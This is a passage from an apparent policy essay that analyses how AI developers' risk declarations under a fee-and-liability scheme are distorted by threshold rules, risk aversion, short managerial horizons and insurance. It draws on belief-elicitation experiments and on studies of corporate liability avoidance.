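A threshold for release gives developers a stronger incentive to under-declare. Suppose the regulator delays any model whose developer declares a risk above 1%, and a delay costs $200 million. If Tarn believes its risk is 2%, declaring 1% adds $39 million to its expected cost under the logarithmic schedule but avoids the delay, so it declares 1%. Every developer with the same delay cost and a believed risk between 1% and about 3.6% would also declare 1%. To make Tarn honest, the regulator would have to multiply the fee and the liability by more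 than five, which would raise the liability for declaring 1% above $230 billion.

The regulator could promise to use the declarations only to calculate fees and liabilities. That would protect the declarations' accuracy, but the public would gain little from numbers that nobody could act on. The promise would also be hard to keep if a developer declared a 10% chance of catastrophe. The Soviet remedy of waiting five years before using the information wouldn't suit AI, because developers replace their models much sooner.

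As a compromise, the regulator could base release decisions mainly on evidence it can check, such as test results, and use declarations to decide what to inspect. Declaring a high risk would then lead to an inspection, which is much less of a burden on a developer than a delay.

### Honesty in the laboratory

Some people misreport even when they have nothing to gain from it. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested a popular payment rule on University of Pittsburgh students, about 60 in each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, the researchers told the students the chance that a red urn would be selected instead of a blue one, for example 80%, and then asked them how likely they thought red was. To answer honestly, the students only had to repeat the number they had been given.

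A student's answer determined the chance of winning $8. A student who stated a probability q of red had a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. A student who was told that the probability of red was 80% and answered 80% had an 84% chance of winning overall. Answering 70% lowered it to 83%, and answering 60% lowered it to 80%. A ten-point misstatement therefore reduced expected winnings by 8 cents.

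The researchers told every student that the most accurate answer gave the best chance of winning. Some students also saw the chance of winning for each possible answer. They gave false answers 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for students who did not see these numbers. Only 15% of the students who saw the numbers were truthful in every round, compared with 50% of those who did not.

When the informed students answered falsely, their answers tended towards 50%, and several said they wanted a reasonable chance of winning whichever urn came up. Giving students a calculator that worked out their overall chance of winning reduced the share of false answers to 32.5%. In another version, students began without the numbers but saw after each round what chance of winning their answers had earned them. The share of false answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

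Danz and colleagues also removed the question about beliefs and asked 162 people to choose between the pairs of lotteries behind the rule. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson concluded that the most popular methods of this kind discourage truthful answers.

These results conflict somewhat with the Malaysian experiment on pollution permits, in which students learned to report honestly by playing. They also apply only partly to companies. A developer with billions at stake can employ people to do the calculation, and it will know the schedules because the regulator has to publish them. A pull towards 50% would make declarations for a rare catastrophe too high, whereas concern for reputation and the wish to release a model favour low ones, so a developer's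 errors might go the other way. But many of the students behind these results gave up a little money to misreport even though they had no reason to lie, so a developer with a reason to lie may well do the same.

Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision in exchange for stronger incentives, for example by asking only whether a probability is above a cutoff. This could help with the release threshold. As the declared risk rises from 0.1% to 10%, the logarithmic schedule reduces the liability by $46 billion in many small steps. The regulator could instead offer the whole $46 billion of relief, for a single fee of $460 million, to developers that say their risk is above 1%.

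If Tarn believes its risk is 2%, the relief is worth $920 million to it. It would lose $460 million by claiming to be below 1%, which is more than the $200 million cost of a delay. Under the logarithmic schedule it would lose only $39 million. Only developers that believe their risk is between 1% and about 1.4% would still understate it. If the regulator knew that a delay cost every developer $200 million, it could reduce the fee to $260 million, and those developers would stop understating their risk too. The regulator would learn only which side of 1% each developer was on, but that is all it needs to decide about a release.

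## How does risk aversion change the declaration?

So far, Tarn has valued a dollar equally in every year. But losing $1 billion would hurt a developer with $2 billion far more than one with $50 billion. Economists call a company risk-averse if it values a dollar more when it is poorer. A catastrophe would leave Tarn much poorer, so if Tarn is risk-averse, it will pay more than the expected saving to reduce its liability. Under a truthful scheme, it does this by declaring a higher risk than it believes.

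Liability coupons show how much higher the declaration is. Suppose Tarn believes its risk is 1%, and a dollar would be worth three times as much to it after a catastrophe as in an ordinary year. A coupon that cancels $1 million of liability is then worth $30,000 to Tarn, up from $10,000 without risk aversion. Risk aversion also slightly raises the effective cost of the coupon, because Tarn pays for it in January and has less money whether or not a catastrophe follows. Each dollar of fees costs Tarn the equivalent of 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $3, or $1.02. Tarn therefore buys every coupon that costs less than $30,000 ÷ 1.02, about $29,400, which means declaring a risk of 2.9%.

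If a dollar is worth k times as much after the catastrophe, the same reasoning gives

q = pk/(1 − p + pk)

For rare events, the developer's declaration is roughly k times its belief. If k is 1, the developer is risk-neutral and declares what it believes. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, derive an equivalent condition for every proper scoring rule that covers a yes-or-no event.

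The value of k depends on how much money the company would have left after the catastrophe. In the next table, a dollar is worth half as much to a company with twice the money, a common assumption in economics. Tarn believes its risk is 1% and faces the logarithmic schedule, with a fee of $100 million per percentage point.

| Tarn's total wealth | Declaration if the scheme's liability is its only loss | Declaration if the catastrophe costs it another $20 billion |
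|---|---|---|
| $54 billion | 2.89% | 7.19% |
| $100 billion | 1.68% | 2.33% |
| $500 billion | 1.10% | 1.15% |

If Tarn had $54 billion and no other losses, it would owe about $35 billion and keep a third of its money, so k is close to 3. The other $20 billion could be ordinary compensation or lost business. Such losses did not affect the cheapest declaration when Tarn was risk-neutral, but now they raise it.

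Risk aversion also raises the amount of harm a developer declares. With a fee t of 1% of the declared amount and a charge of m = 10 times any harm above it, a risk-neutral developer declares the amount that it thinks harm has a 0.1% chance of exceeding. If a dollar is worth k times as much to the developer when harm exceeds the declaration, that chance falls to roughly t/(mk), or 0.033% when k is 3. A developer that sees a 0.2% chance of an incident, with any damage up to $10 billion equally likely, declares $5 billion if it is risk-neutral and $8.3 billion if k is 3.

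Risk aversion can also raise declared amounts that would otherwise be too low. A risk-neutral developer that sees a 0.05% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe declares zero, because each dollar declared costs one cent and saves half a cent on average. If k stays at 3, a risk-averse developer values that saving at about one and a half cents, so it declares the full amount.

### Owners, managers and ruin

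How risk-averse a company is depends on whose money it is protecting. A $46 billion loss at Tarn would barely affect a pension fund that also holds shares in a thousand other companies. If Tarn's managers act for shareholders like this, k is close to 1 and Tarn declares close to 1%. But k may be well above 1 if the catastrophe would lower the whole stock market, or if the managers are protecting their own jobs and savings.

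The effect reverses if Tarn expects the catastrophe to bankrupt it. Its owners then gain nothing from relief from liability, so k is zero and Tarn declares as little risk as the rules allow.

If ruin is possible but not certain, k is an average over the possible catastrophes. Suppose 60% of the catastrophes Tarn can imagine would ruin it anyway, and in the other 40% a dollar would be worth twice as much as usual. Then k is 0.8 and Tarn declares 0.8%, slightly less than it believes. So a company may declare more risk as its possible losses approach its total wealth, then much less once they exceed it.

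### Experiments with dice

*Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* recounts a 1970 result by Winkler and Murphy on the quadratic score. They showed that, for particular attitudes to money, a risk-averse forecaster reports the possible outcomes as almost equally likely, while a risk-seeking one reports very sharp probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, risk aversion therefore moves reports towards 50%, because a forecaster earns less under the usual scores when the outcome she called unlikely happens, and hedging towards 50% narrows the gap. By contrast, Tarn is poorer after a catastrophe whatever it declares, so it would declare too much even if it believed the risk was 60%.

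Armantier and Treich tested these predictions in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, in 2009, on 301 current and former university students. Each student considered 30 events that depended on the roll of two ten-sided dice, with true probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event, the student picked one row of a table, where each row listed what she would receive if the event happened and if it did not. The payments followed the quadratic score and went up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. Armantier and Treich then changed the payments for other groups.

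With ordinary pay, the students overstated the probability of unlikely events and understated that of likely ones, as risk aversion predicts. Multiplying the pay by ten, which raised the maximum to slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary, made the errors larger. A regulator that raises fees and liabilities to discourage small misstatements might therefore make declarations less accurate. In theory, higher stakes can either increase or reduce the bias, depending on how a person's risk aversion changes with income.

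Students who received a flat fee and only imagined the larger payments gave less biased but more erratic answers. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, which also suggests that elaborate methods designed to reward truthful answers do not always produce better answers than simply asking. But neither result is a good reason to rely on just asking AI developers, who have far more to gain from a false answer than these participants did.

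Some students in Ouagadougou received a bonus if the event happened, whereas Tarn loses money in a catastrophe. The theory predicts that the bonus will lower the reported probability and that Tarn's other losses will raise its declaration. The bonus did lower reports, and 8,000 francs lowered them more than 2,000 did. However, the effect was weaker than predicted, and it was not obvious for the least likely events, which most resemble a catastrophe.

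Other students could bet up to 2,000 francs on the event. They tended to bet heavily on likely events but report lower probabilities for them, so that the score would pay more if they lost the bet. This is hedging, or taking one risk to offset another. A developer could also hedge, for example by buying a financial contract that pays out if technology shares collapse. The developer would then have more money after a catastrophe, so it would declare a lower risk, and the regulator might never learn of the contract.

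The errors were also larger when the probabilities were harder to work out, as with the sum of the two dice. Ordinary risk aversion does not predict this. The risk of an AI catastrophe is much harder to work out than the odds for two dice, so even a regulator that knew k might not be able to predict a developer's error.

### Why over-declaring is not harmless

How much a developer exaggerates its risk depends on its wealth. A regulator might welcome over-declaring if every developer exaggerated by the same factor, but a poorer developer can declare a higher risk than a richer one that is more dangerous. With $54 billion and a believed risk of 1%, Tarn declares 2.9%. A competitor with $500 billion and a believed risk of 2% declares about 2.2%. The regulator would inspect Tarn first, and Tarn would pay a fee of $289 million while the competitor, with twice the believed risk, paid $216 million.

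If the declaration covers several sizes of harm, a more optimistic developer can appear more worried than another, even if both are equally risk-averse. *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) proves this for standard scores with three or more outcomes. Suppose one developer thinks that no harm, moderate harm and disaster are equally likely, and honestly reports a one-third chance of each. Another thinks that disaster has slightly less than a one-third chance, moderate harm has no chance, and no harm has the rest. The second developer is more optimistic, but risk aversion leads her to report a chance of disaster above one third, so she appears more worried than the first.

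Risk aversion offsets some of the pressure to sound safe. If each declared percentage point costs Tarn $50 million in lost business and k is 3, Tarn declares about 2% instead of 2.9%. The two errors will rarely cancel exactly, though, because risk aversion depends on a company's wealth and the pressure to sound safe depends on its customers.

### Correcting the declaration

The most direct remedy is to measure each person's bias and remove it. In *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) first ask people about events with known probabilities and score their answers with the quadratic score. If someone reports 65% for events that have a 75% chance, the researchers read that person's later reports of 65% as 75%.

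Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, identify two problems with this method. Without a further assumption, it works only for events that a person thinks more likely than not, which excludes rare catastrophes. Also, people with a range of beliefs around 50% may all report exactly 50%, so nobody can tell their beliefs apart. Their version fixes both problems, but they leave losses to future studies, and Tarn's scheme involves only losses.

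The first step is also a problem with a company, because to learn how much Tarn would value a dollar after losing $35 billion, the regulator would have to offer it bets of that size on dice. The regulator could try to estimate k from Tarn's accounts instead, but any error would carry over to the corrected risk. If k is 2, Tarn declares 1.98% when it believes the risk is 1%. A regulator that assumed k was 3 would conclude that Tarn believes it is 0.67%.

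Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller offer a method that requires only the distribution of risk attitudes in a group, not each member's attitude. It recovers the group's average belief when there are many forecasters, but there are only a few large AI developers, and a regulator needs to tell them apart.

A simpler approach is to reduce k by making the liability smaller. If Tarn has $54 billion, it declares 1.5% instead of 2.9% under the reduced schedule, which subtracts $23 billion from every liability. Halving every liability would lower the declaration almost as much, to 1.6%. But it would also halve the amount a risk-neutral developer loses by lying, whereas subtracting a constant leaves that amount unchanged.

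### Paying in lottery tickets

Economists can also pay people in chances to win a prize, as Danz and colleagues did in Pittsburgh. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) explains that this should remove the effect of risk aversion, because a report then affects only the chance of winning, and everyone prefers a higher chance, however risk-averse they are.

Hossain and Okui compared the lottery payment with the quadratic score on 153 students at Hokkaido University in Japan, who predicted the colour of a ball drawn from an urn whose contents they knew. The students' typical error was about 10 percentage points with the lottery payment and 13 with the quadratic score. More risk-averse students gave reports closer to 50% under the quadratic score, but not under the lottery payment. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same pattern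 among 120 participants in Melbourne. Risk-averse participants were off by an average of 15 points under the quadratic score and 9 under the lottery payment.

This evidence is encouraging, but the Pittsburgh students answered less honestly once they saw their chances of winning, which a company would certainly study.

For Tarn, the prize would become a fixed penalty of, say, $50 billion, and the declaration would set the chance of having to pay it. If the reduced schedule were converted this way, a declaration of 1% would give Tarn about a 46% chance of paying the penalty after a catastrophe. The fee would also have to become a chance of paying the penalty, because a cash fee would bring back some of the bias. Tarn would therefore have a 0.2% chance of losing $50 billion in a year when its models harmed nobody, and governments are unlikely to collect such a penalty.

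Lottery payment also fails if the forecaster has a personal stake in the event, as Hossain and Okui acknowledge. Every developer has such a stake, because after a catastrophe it would lose customers and owe compensation. It would then value escaping the penalty differently than in an ordinary year. Armantier and Treich cite a 1995 result by Karni and Safra showing that if the person asking cannot observe the stake, no method based on such trade-offs gives unbiased beliefs, even if she knows exactly how the forecaster values money.

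### Letting developers insure the liability

Insurance suits a company facing a rare, very large loss better, because it reduces the loss itself. But it also makes the declaration reflect the insurer's price instead of the company's own estimate of its risk. Suppose an insurer will cover Tarn's liability for 1.5 cents per dollar. Tarn then buys every coupon that costs less than 1.5 cents per dollar of relief and insures the rest. It declares 1.5%, whether it believes its risk is 1% or 5%. With full cover, it pays a fee of $150 million and a premium of $630 million on the remaining $42 billion of liability.

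Armantier and Treich derive the same effect for a forecaster who can bet on the event. Over a range of beliefs, her best report depends only on the odds of the bet. In their experiment, students' reports in this range came to vary less with their beliefs, but still varied somewhat.

An insured developer thus declares its insurer's price. This price could be very useful to the regulator if the insurer has examined the developer's models and priced its risk individually. If the insurer charges every developer the same, the regulator learns nothing about how their risks differ. The price would also include a margin above the expected loss, because paying out $42 billion for one client would leave most insurers much poorer too. If that margin were the same percentage for every developer, the declarations would at least still rank developers by expected loss.

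The regulator could require Tarn to insure 90% of the liability and bear the other 10%. Tarn's own share would then be about $4 billion, small enough compared with its $54 billion to leave it almost risk-neutral if it has no other large losses. Its cheapest declaration would be close to

q = 0.9 × the insurer's price + 0.1 × p

At a price of 1.5%, Tarn would declare about 1.45% if it believed its risk was 1%, and 1.85% if it believed 5%. A regulator that knew the price could calculate Tarn's belief from the declaration, but an error of 0.1 percentage points in the declaration would put that estimate off by a full point. If Tarn bore half the liability, the same error would put the estimate off by only 0.2 points, but Tarn would have about $20 billion at risk, and its risk aversion would again raise the declaration.

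## How do short horizons change the declaration?

A developer pays its fee in January, but it may not pay the liability for years. Investigators first have to establish what happened, a court has to trace the harm to the developer's models, and the developer may then appeal. Most managers worry less about a bill due in five years than about one due this month. This impatience lowers Tarn's declaration, whereas risk aversion raised it.

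Suppose Tarn gives a dollar of future liability the weight s, a number between 0 and 1, compared with a dollar paid today. Its expected cost is then F(q) + spL(q), which is lowest where F′(q) = −spL′(q). A truthful scheme sets F′(q) = −qL′(q), so the cheapest declaration is

q = sp

If s is 0.5, Tarn values each liability coupon at half what it otherwise would, so it declares 0.5% when it believes its risk is 1%. This happens under every truthful schedule because s applies to the whole liability. Doubt about whether anyone will trace the harm lowers the declaration further. If Tarn also expects to escape half its liability, it declares 0.25%.

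### A five-year wait

Ordinary discounting is one reason s can be below 1. If Tarn can earn 10% a year on its money, $62 invested today grows to $100 in five years, so Tarn treats a $100 liability due in five years as a cost of $62, which gives an s of 0.62.

The person who chooses the declaration may also leave Tarn. If she has a 20% chance of leaving each year, she has a 33% chance of still being there in five years. If she cares about the liability only while she works there, she gives it a weight of 0.33 before discounting. With discounting, s falls to about 0.2. The table shows what she declares when she believes the risk is 1%.

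| Delay before Tarn pays | Discounting at 10% a year | 20% yearly chance of leaving | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.91% | 0.80% | 0.73% |
| 2 years | 0.83% | 0.64% | 0.53% |
| 5 years | 0.62% | 0.33% | 0.20% |
| 10 years | 0.39% | 0.11% | 0.04% |

Under the logarithmic schedule, with a fee of $100 million per percentage point, declaring 0.2% instead of 1% saves Tarn $80 million in January. It also adds $16 billion to the liability, which has an expected cost of $161 million. But the manager counts that cost as only $33 million, which is less than the fee saving, so she prefers the lower declaration.

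With a ten-year delay, she would prefer to declare less than 0.1%, the lowest declaration permitted. Anyone with the same horizon who believes the risk is at most about 2.4% would then declare 0.1%.

Developers have different horizons, so a regulator who ranks them by their declarations can get their order wrong. A patient developer with an s of 0.8 and a believed risk of 1% declares 0.8%, while an impatient one with an s of 0.2 and a believed risk of 3% declares 0.6% and looks safer. If every developer had the same s, the ranking would be correct, and the regulator could divide each declaration by s to recover the developer's believed risk.

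Short horizons also lower declared amounts of harm. With a fee rate of t and a charge of m on each dollar above the declaration, the developer's expected cost becomes tD + sm × E[max(H − D, 0)]. This is lowest where

P(H > D) = t/(ms)

If t is 1%, m is 10 and s is 0.2, the developer accepts about a 0.5% chance of exceeding its declaration, up from 0.1% if it is patient. In the earlier example, an incident could do any amount of damage up to $10 billion, with all amounts equally likely. A developer that sees a 1% chance of this incident declares $9 billion if it is patient and about $5 billion if s is 0.2. One that sees a 0.2% chance declares $5 billion if it is patient and nothing if s is 0.2, because even the first dollar of cover is not worth buying.

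### Impatience and risk aversion together

If a dollar would be worth k times as much to Tarn after the catastrophe, each dollar of liability weighs k times as heavily because of risk aversion and s times as heavily because of the delay. For rare events, the declaration is therefore roughly

q = skp

With a k of 3 and an s of 0.2, Tarn declares about 0.6% when it believes the risk is 1%. It declares what it believes only if k happens to equal 1/s, which is about 5 here.

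Nothing makes k and s match, because k depends mostly on how much money the company would have left, and s mostly on how long the case takes and who is in charge. Suppose again that a dollar is worth half as much to a company with twice the money, and that the scheme's liability is the only loss. Suppose also that s is 0.2 and that three developers each believe their risk is 1%. The one with $54 billion declares about 1.2%, because a liability of $44 billion would leave it nearly broke. The one with $100 billion declares 0.44%, and the one with $500 billion declares 0.23%. The first declaration is close to the 1% it believes only by luck. The regulator would conclude that the poorest developer was five times as dangerous as the richest, though both believe their risk is the same.

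Impatience may also reduce k, because a manager who expects to be gone before Tarn pays has no reason to fear that the payment will leave Tarn poor.

### Competition and the price of waiting

A discount rate of 10% may be far too low for a company racing its competitors. If spending on computing power this year determines whether a developer still has customers in three years, a dollar today is worth much more to it than a dollar later. A developer that requires a 50% annual return treats each dollar of liability due in five years as about 13 cents today, even if its managers never leave.

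Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described this kind of pressure when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He also concludes that Anthropic will slow the development of the most advanced models only as part of an industry-wide effort.

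In the same filing, Anthropic warns investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. So a company can take a danger seriously enough to put it in a legal document and still believe it can't wait.

The filing doesn't show how heavily Anthropic discounts the future, though. Companies selling shares have reason to list every threat they can think of, because a warning makes it harder for investors to complain later. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's list of risks is about 69,800 words long, while Meta's is 15,600.

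Other parts of the filing suggest a longer horizon. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company more or less indefinitely through a special class of shares. If their chance of leaving is 3% a year instead of 20%, s is about 0.53 at a 10% discount rate. A rival with hired managers and the same beliefs could easily declare less than half as much risk.

### Managers who don't pay the penalty

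Tarn's owners should object to a manager who leaves the liability to her successor, because in five years they will either still own the company or have sold their shares to buyers who took the liability into account. If the owners could make the manager act as they wish, her chance of leaving would not matter, and s would reflect only discounting.

In *Value at Risk and Precommitment*, Daripa and Varotto (1998) examined whether owners have that much control under the pre-commitment approach to bank capital. The owners pay the penalty for a breach, but they usually cannot set a manager's pay below zero, and most dismissed managers find other jobs. The manager therefore shares in the gains from a risky bet but not in the penalty.

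In the full model of *Agency incentives and reputational distortions* (Daripa and Varotto, 1997), the right salary solves the problem if managers care only about money. In the paper's example, the manager earns nothing after a large loss, two-thirds of the top salary if the bank breaks even and the full amount after a moderate gain, so she has twice as much to lose as to gain. The owners can make her as cautious as they like by narrowing the range of results over which her pay changes.

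The contract fails if some managers also want to be known for spectacular results. A manager who wants this enough will take the largest risk available whatever her salary, and the owners can't identify her in advance. A stricter contract would restrain more of these managers, but it would also make the others so cautious that the bank would earn very little. The owners therefore choose a less strict contract and accept some chance of a reckless manager.

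In this model, the managers choose how much risk to take after the bank has committed its capital. Similarly, Tarn's owners might honestly declare a 1% risk in January and then find that an ambitious head of research had raised it to 3% by June.

Daripa and Varotto also found that publicly disclosing breaches can distort choices in the opposite direction. A breach in a small trading business damages the whole bank's reputation, so a bank with a large lending business may commit too much capital or stop trading almost entirely. Similarly, a technology company that earns most of its money outside AI might declare too much risk, while a start-up with little reputation to lose would not.

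Their later paper, *Ex Ante Versus Ex Post Regulation of Bank Capital* (Daripa and Varotto, 2006), is less pessimistic about managers. It cites American studies of companies that filed for bankruptcy, in which half the managers lost their jobs and those who stayed received on average only 35% of their previous pay. A manager who expects to be there when the company fails may therefore be more cautious than its shareholders, who can lose only what they invested. She may be less cautious about a liability that takes five years to arrive if she expects to have left by then.

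The 2006 model compares penalties after a loss with capital rules set in advance. Penalties make full use of what the bank knows about its own risk, but their effect depends on the manager's attitude to risk, which the regulator cannot see. Advance rules are less sensitive to that attitude but waste the bank's knowledge. Combining the two works better than using either alone, unless the bank assesses its own risk poorly, in which case the regulator should rely on advance rules only. That exception may well cover AI developers, who have no record of past catastrophes to learn from.

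### Probation after a breach

Daripa and Varotto's remedy, which Parkinson adapted, was to return a bank to the standard rule for a time after a breach. The threat of this probation works on the risk-loving managers whom salaries cannot restrain, because a reckless bet today might leave them unable to bet for years.

But Daripa and Varotto acknowledge that it would fail for a manager who heavily discounts the future or expects to leave soon, like the one who declares 0.2%.

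The threat of probation is also too remote if only a catastrophe triggers it. If Tarn's risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year and its manager has a 20% chance of leaving each year, there is only about a 5% chance that she will see a catastrophe before she leaves. To influence her, the regulator would have to impose probation after smaller incidents that happen every few years, such as an agent breaking into an outside system. It would then need rules for which incidents count.

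### Owners who leave first

Sometimes the owners themselves plan to be gone before the harm appears. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers such as workplace exposure to toxic materials, where disease appears long afterward. A company facing large damages has a strong reason to avoid paying them, and the delay gives it many ways to do so. One is to hand the dangerous task to a small separate company that will have few assets when the claims arrive.

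The pesticide Kepone is a well-known example. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted its production to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) reports that Kepone dust covered the plant floor and emissions occasionally stopped traffic nearby. When the Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, the company was worth $32, and it never paid.

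Ringleb and Wiggins looked for the same pattern in the entry of small companies across the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when courts and legislatures changed the liability rules. They linked the changes to substantial shifts in entry in risky industries. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found that production by small companies also grew in industries where workers' exposure to hazardous materials created legal risk. The two studies share an author, so they are not fully independent.

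Alberini and Austin tested the idea on chemical spills from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40. In their first version, they wrote that the practice of moving risky processes into small firms "appears to be widespread". Two years later, they wrote that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but had not necessarily grown in number in response to strict liability (Austin and Alberini, 2001). In the published version (Alberini and Austin, 2002), they still link smaller firms to more spills in strict-liability states.

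This weakens the claim that liability creates new small companies, but it doesn't settle the question for delayed harm. People usually notice a chemical spill within hours, whereas a worker may fall ill decades after exposure, which gives the company much more time to shed its assets. Both lines of research suggest that risk ends up with companies that can't pay for the harm. An AI developer could likewise license its most dangerous model to a start-up, which would file the lowest declaration allowed. The regulator would have to hold the original developer liable too.

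### Closing the company in time

Owners can also run a company for a few profitable years and close it before the liability arises. Mason and Swanson (1996), in *Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation*, call this looting. In their model, the damage occurs about twenty years after the investment. Owners who plan to close after ten years spend nothing on prevention, because they will not pay for the harm. For these owners s is zero, and they would file the minimum under a declaration scheme.

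Looting is most profitable when a company's equipment is easy to sell and not very productive, and when spending on safety does little to reduce the danger. In one of Mason and Swanson's simulations, looting was more profitable than operating responsibly if owners could recover more than 86% of their equipment's value. Their example is American toxic waste dumps, where about 10,000 sites were abandoned and clean-up costs exceed $100 billion. Oil companies, by contrast, stayed in business and pooled their risks because their rigs and tankers earned far more in use than they would have in a sale.

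A large AI developer looks more like the oil company, because its brand and teams would lose most of their value if it closed, but a small developer that rents its computing power has much less to lose. The legal scholar Mark Roe doubted in 1986 that early closure would be common, given how managers run modern corporations. Mason and Swanson's simulations show when looting would be profitable but not how often owners do it.

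### Shortening the wait

The regulator can ask for a new declaration every year, which helps if the alternative is a single declaration covering several years. Suppose Tarn pays at the end of the year in which the catastrophe happens, and its manager discounts at 10% a year and has a 20% chance of leaving each year. Her average s is 0.42 with one declaration for five years and 0.73 with yearly declarations. If she believes the risk is 1% a year, yearly declarations raise the risk she declares from 0.42% to 0.73%.

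Yearly declarations don't shorten the time a court takes. If Tarn pays four years after the declaration year ends, s is back to 0.2. Liability also has to follow the declaration for the year the harm occurred. Otherwise a developer that discovered hidden damage could declare a high risk just before the damage came to light and owe much less.

Collecting the money sooner would be more effective. If the developer had to pay a provisional sum within a year of the catastrophe, to be corrected when the court ruled, s would rise from 0.2 to 0.73. The regulator could also charge interest from the date of the harm. Interest of 10% a year would cancel Tarn's discounting, so only the chance that the manager leaves would reduce s, which would be 0.33. A developer that required a 50% return would still prefer to pay later.

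### Making managers wait for their money

Deferred pay keeps a manager's money at stake after she leaves. British regulators went ahead with rules that may require bankers to return bonuses for up to ten years. City AM's *Bank of England* reports a warning on the central bank's blog that such rules, if badly designed, can encourage risk-taking and short-termism, particularly if bonuses reward financial performance rather than risk management.

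The design of a deferred bonus matters even more in a declaration scheme. Suppose Tarn's manager loses a $2 million deferred bonus after any catastrophe. The bonus gives her a reason to prevent one, but no reason to declare honestly, because she loses the same amount whatever she declared. To encourage an honest declaration, her loss has to be larger the lower the risk she declared.

One way to arrange this is to charge her the same small share of both payments. If her share is 0.01%, declaring 1% would cost her $10,000 in fees now and $4.6 million if the catastrophe happens, even if she has left by then. Declaring 0.2% would save her $8,000 but add $16,000 to her expected loss, or $10,000 when discounted over five years. Her cheapest declaration would then be 0.62% rather than 0.2%, or 1% if the sum she owed grew at 10% a year.

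The deferred account would need to hold close to $7 million, her share of the liability for the lowest declaration. If it held only $2 million, she would lose all of it after almost any declaration and would again prefer the lowest. A loss of several million dollars would also ruin many managers, so k would be well above 1 and she might declare too much.

Personal liability has the same advantage because it follows a manager into her next job. It also has the same limit, because she can pay only what she owns. It suits wealthy founders better than hired managers. Daripa and Varotto mention that large lenders often demand personal guarantees from managers who own their companies. A company could undo the effect of personal liability by promising to reimburse the manager or buying her insurance, so the regulator would have to forbid both.

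Owners may not want to fix the problem. *Bankers' pay and excessive risk* (Thanassoulis and Tanaka, 2015) treats bankers' pay as a conflict among managers, shareholders and taxpayers. If Tarn's shareholders expect the government to cover part of the losses from a catastrophe, they have little reason to write a contract that makes their manager worry about that risk.

### Raising the liability

If s is 0.2, the regulator could multiply the liability by five to make up for how much the manager discounts the future bill. For a declaration of 1%, Tarn would then owe about $230 billion instead of $46 billion, and it couldn't pay that much. Cutting the fee to a fifth would restore the same balance without raising the liability, but the incentive would be much weaker. Declaring 0.5% instead of 1% would cost the manager only about $4 million by her own reckoning, compared with $19 million for a patient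 developer under the original fee.

Either correction requires the regulator to know s. Suppose it assumes that s is 0.2. A developer that believes its risk is 1% will declare 3% if s is actually 0.6, and 0.25% if s is actually 0.05. The regulator can't discover the error from the filings, because a declaration depends only on the product of s and p. Without a correction, a filing of 0.2% could come from a patient developer that believes its risk is 0.2% or an impatient one that believes its risk is 1%.

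### Deposits and insurance

Mason and Swanson argue that better liability rules cannot stop looting, because the company will be gone before the rules apply. They recommend requiring insurance, a deposit or a minimum level of assets from the start. A deposit required only at closure would come too late, since owners who planned to loot would already have emptied the company.

The deposit should be the same for every developer. If Tarn had to deposit the full liability for its own declaration, declaring a lower risk would tie up more money. Suppose tying up a dollar for five years costs five cents. Even a patient Tarn that believed its risk was 1% would then declare about 6% to keep the deposit small. A fixed deposit avoids this and prevents the owners from escaping liability, but it doesn't make them patient, because they lose the money only when the court rules. It would also be expensive.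 Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so a $46 billion deposit would tie up about a third of it.

There is good evidence that compulsory insurance changes what small companies do. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas requirement that made it harder for oil and gas producers to avoid liability through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially and their output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

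Insurance also brings the cost of a low declaration forward, because Tarn pays the premium in January along with the fee. An impatient manager then compares two bills due at the same time, but her declaration again depends mostly on the insurer's price rather than her own belief about the risk. If Tarn insures 90% of the liability at 1.5 cents per dollar and s is 0.2, the manager declares 1.37% when she believes the risk is 1% and 1.45% when she believes it is 5%.

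## Would the scheme also lead developers to study and reduce their risk?

An honest declaration helps a regulator find the most dangerous developers, but it doesn't make any of them safer. To become safer, Tarn has to spend money on longer tests and better safeguards, or decide not to build some models. It will do so if the savings exceed the cost.

Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm, and the liability in the schedule is everything Tarn would owe, including compensation. The fee is $100 million per percentage point, and liability follows the matching logarithmic formula. The regulator sets the constant L₀ at $54 billion so that a developer declaring 1% would owe $100 billion after a catastrophe. If Tarn cuts its risk from 1% to 0.9% and declares honestly both times, its fee falls by $10 million and its expected liability by about $90 million. The total saving of about $100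 million matches the reduction in expected harm to the public.

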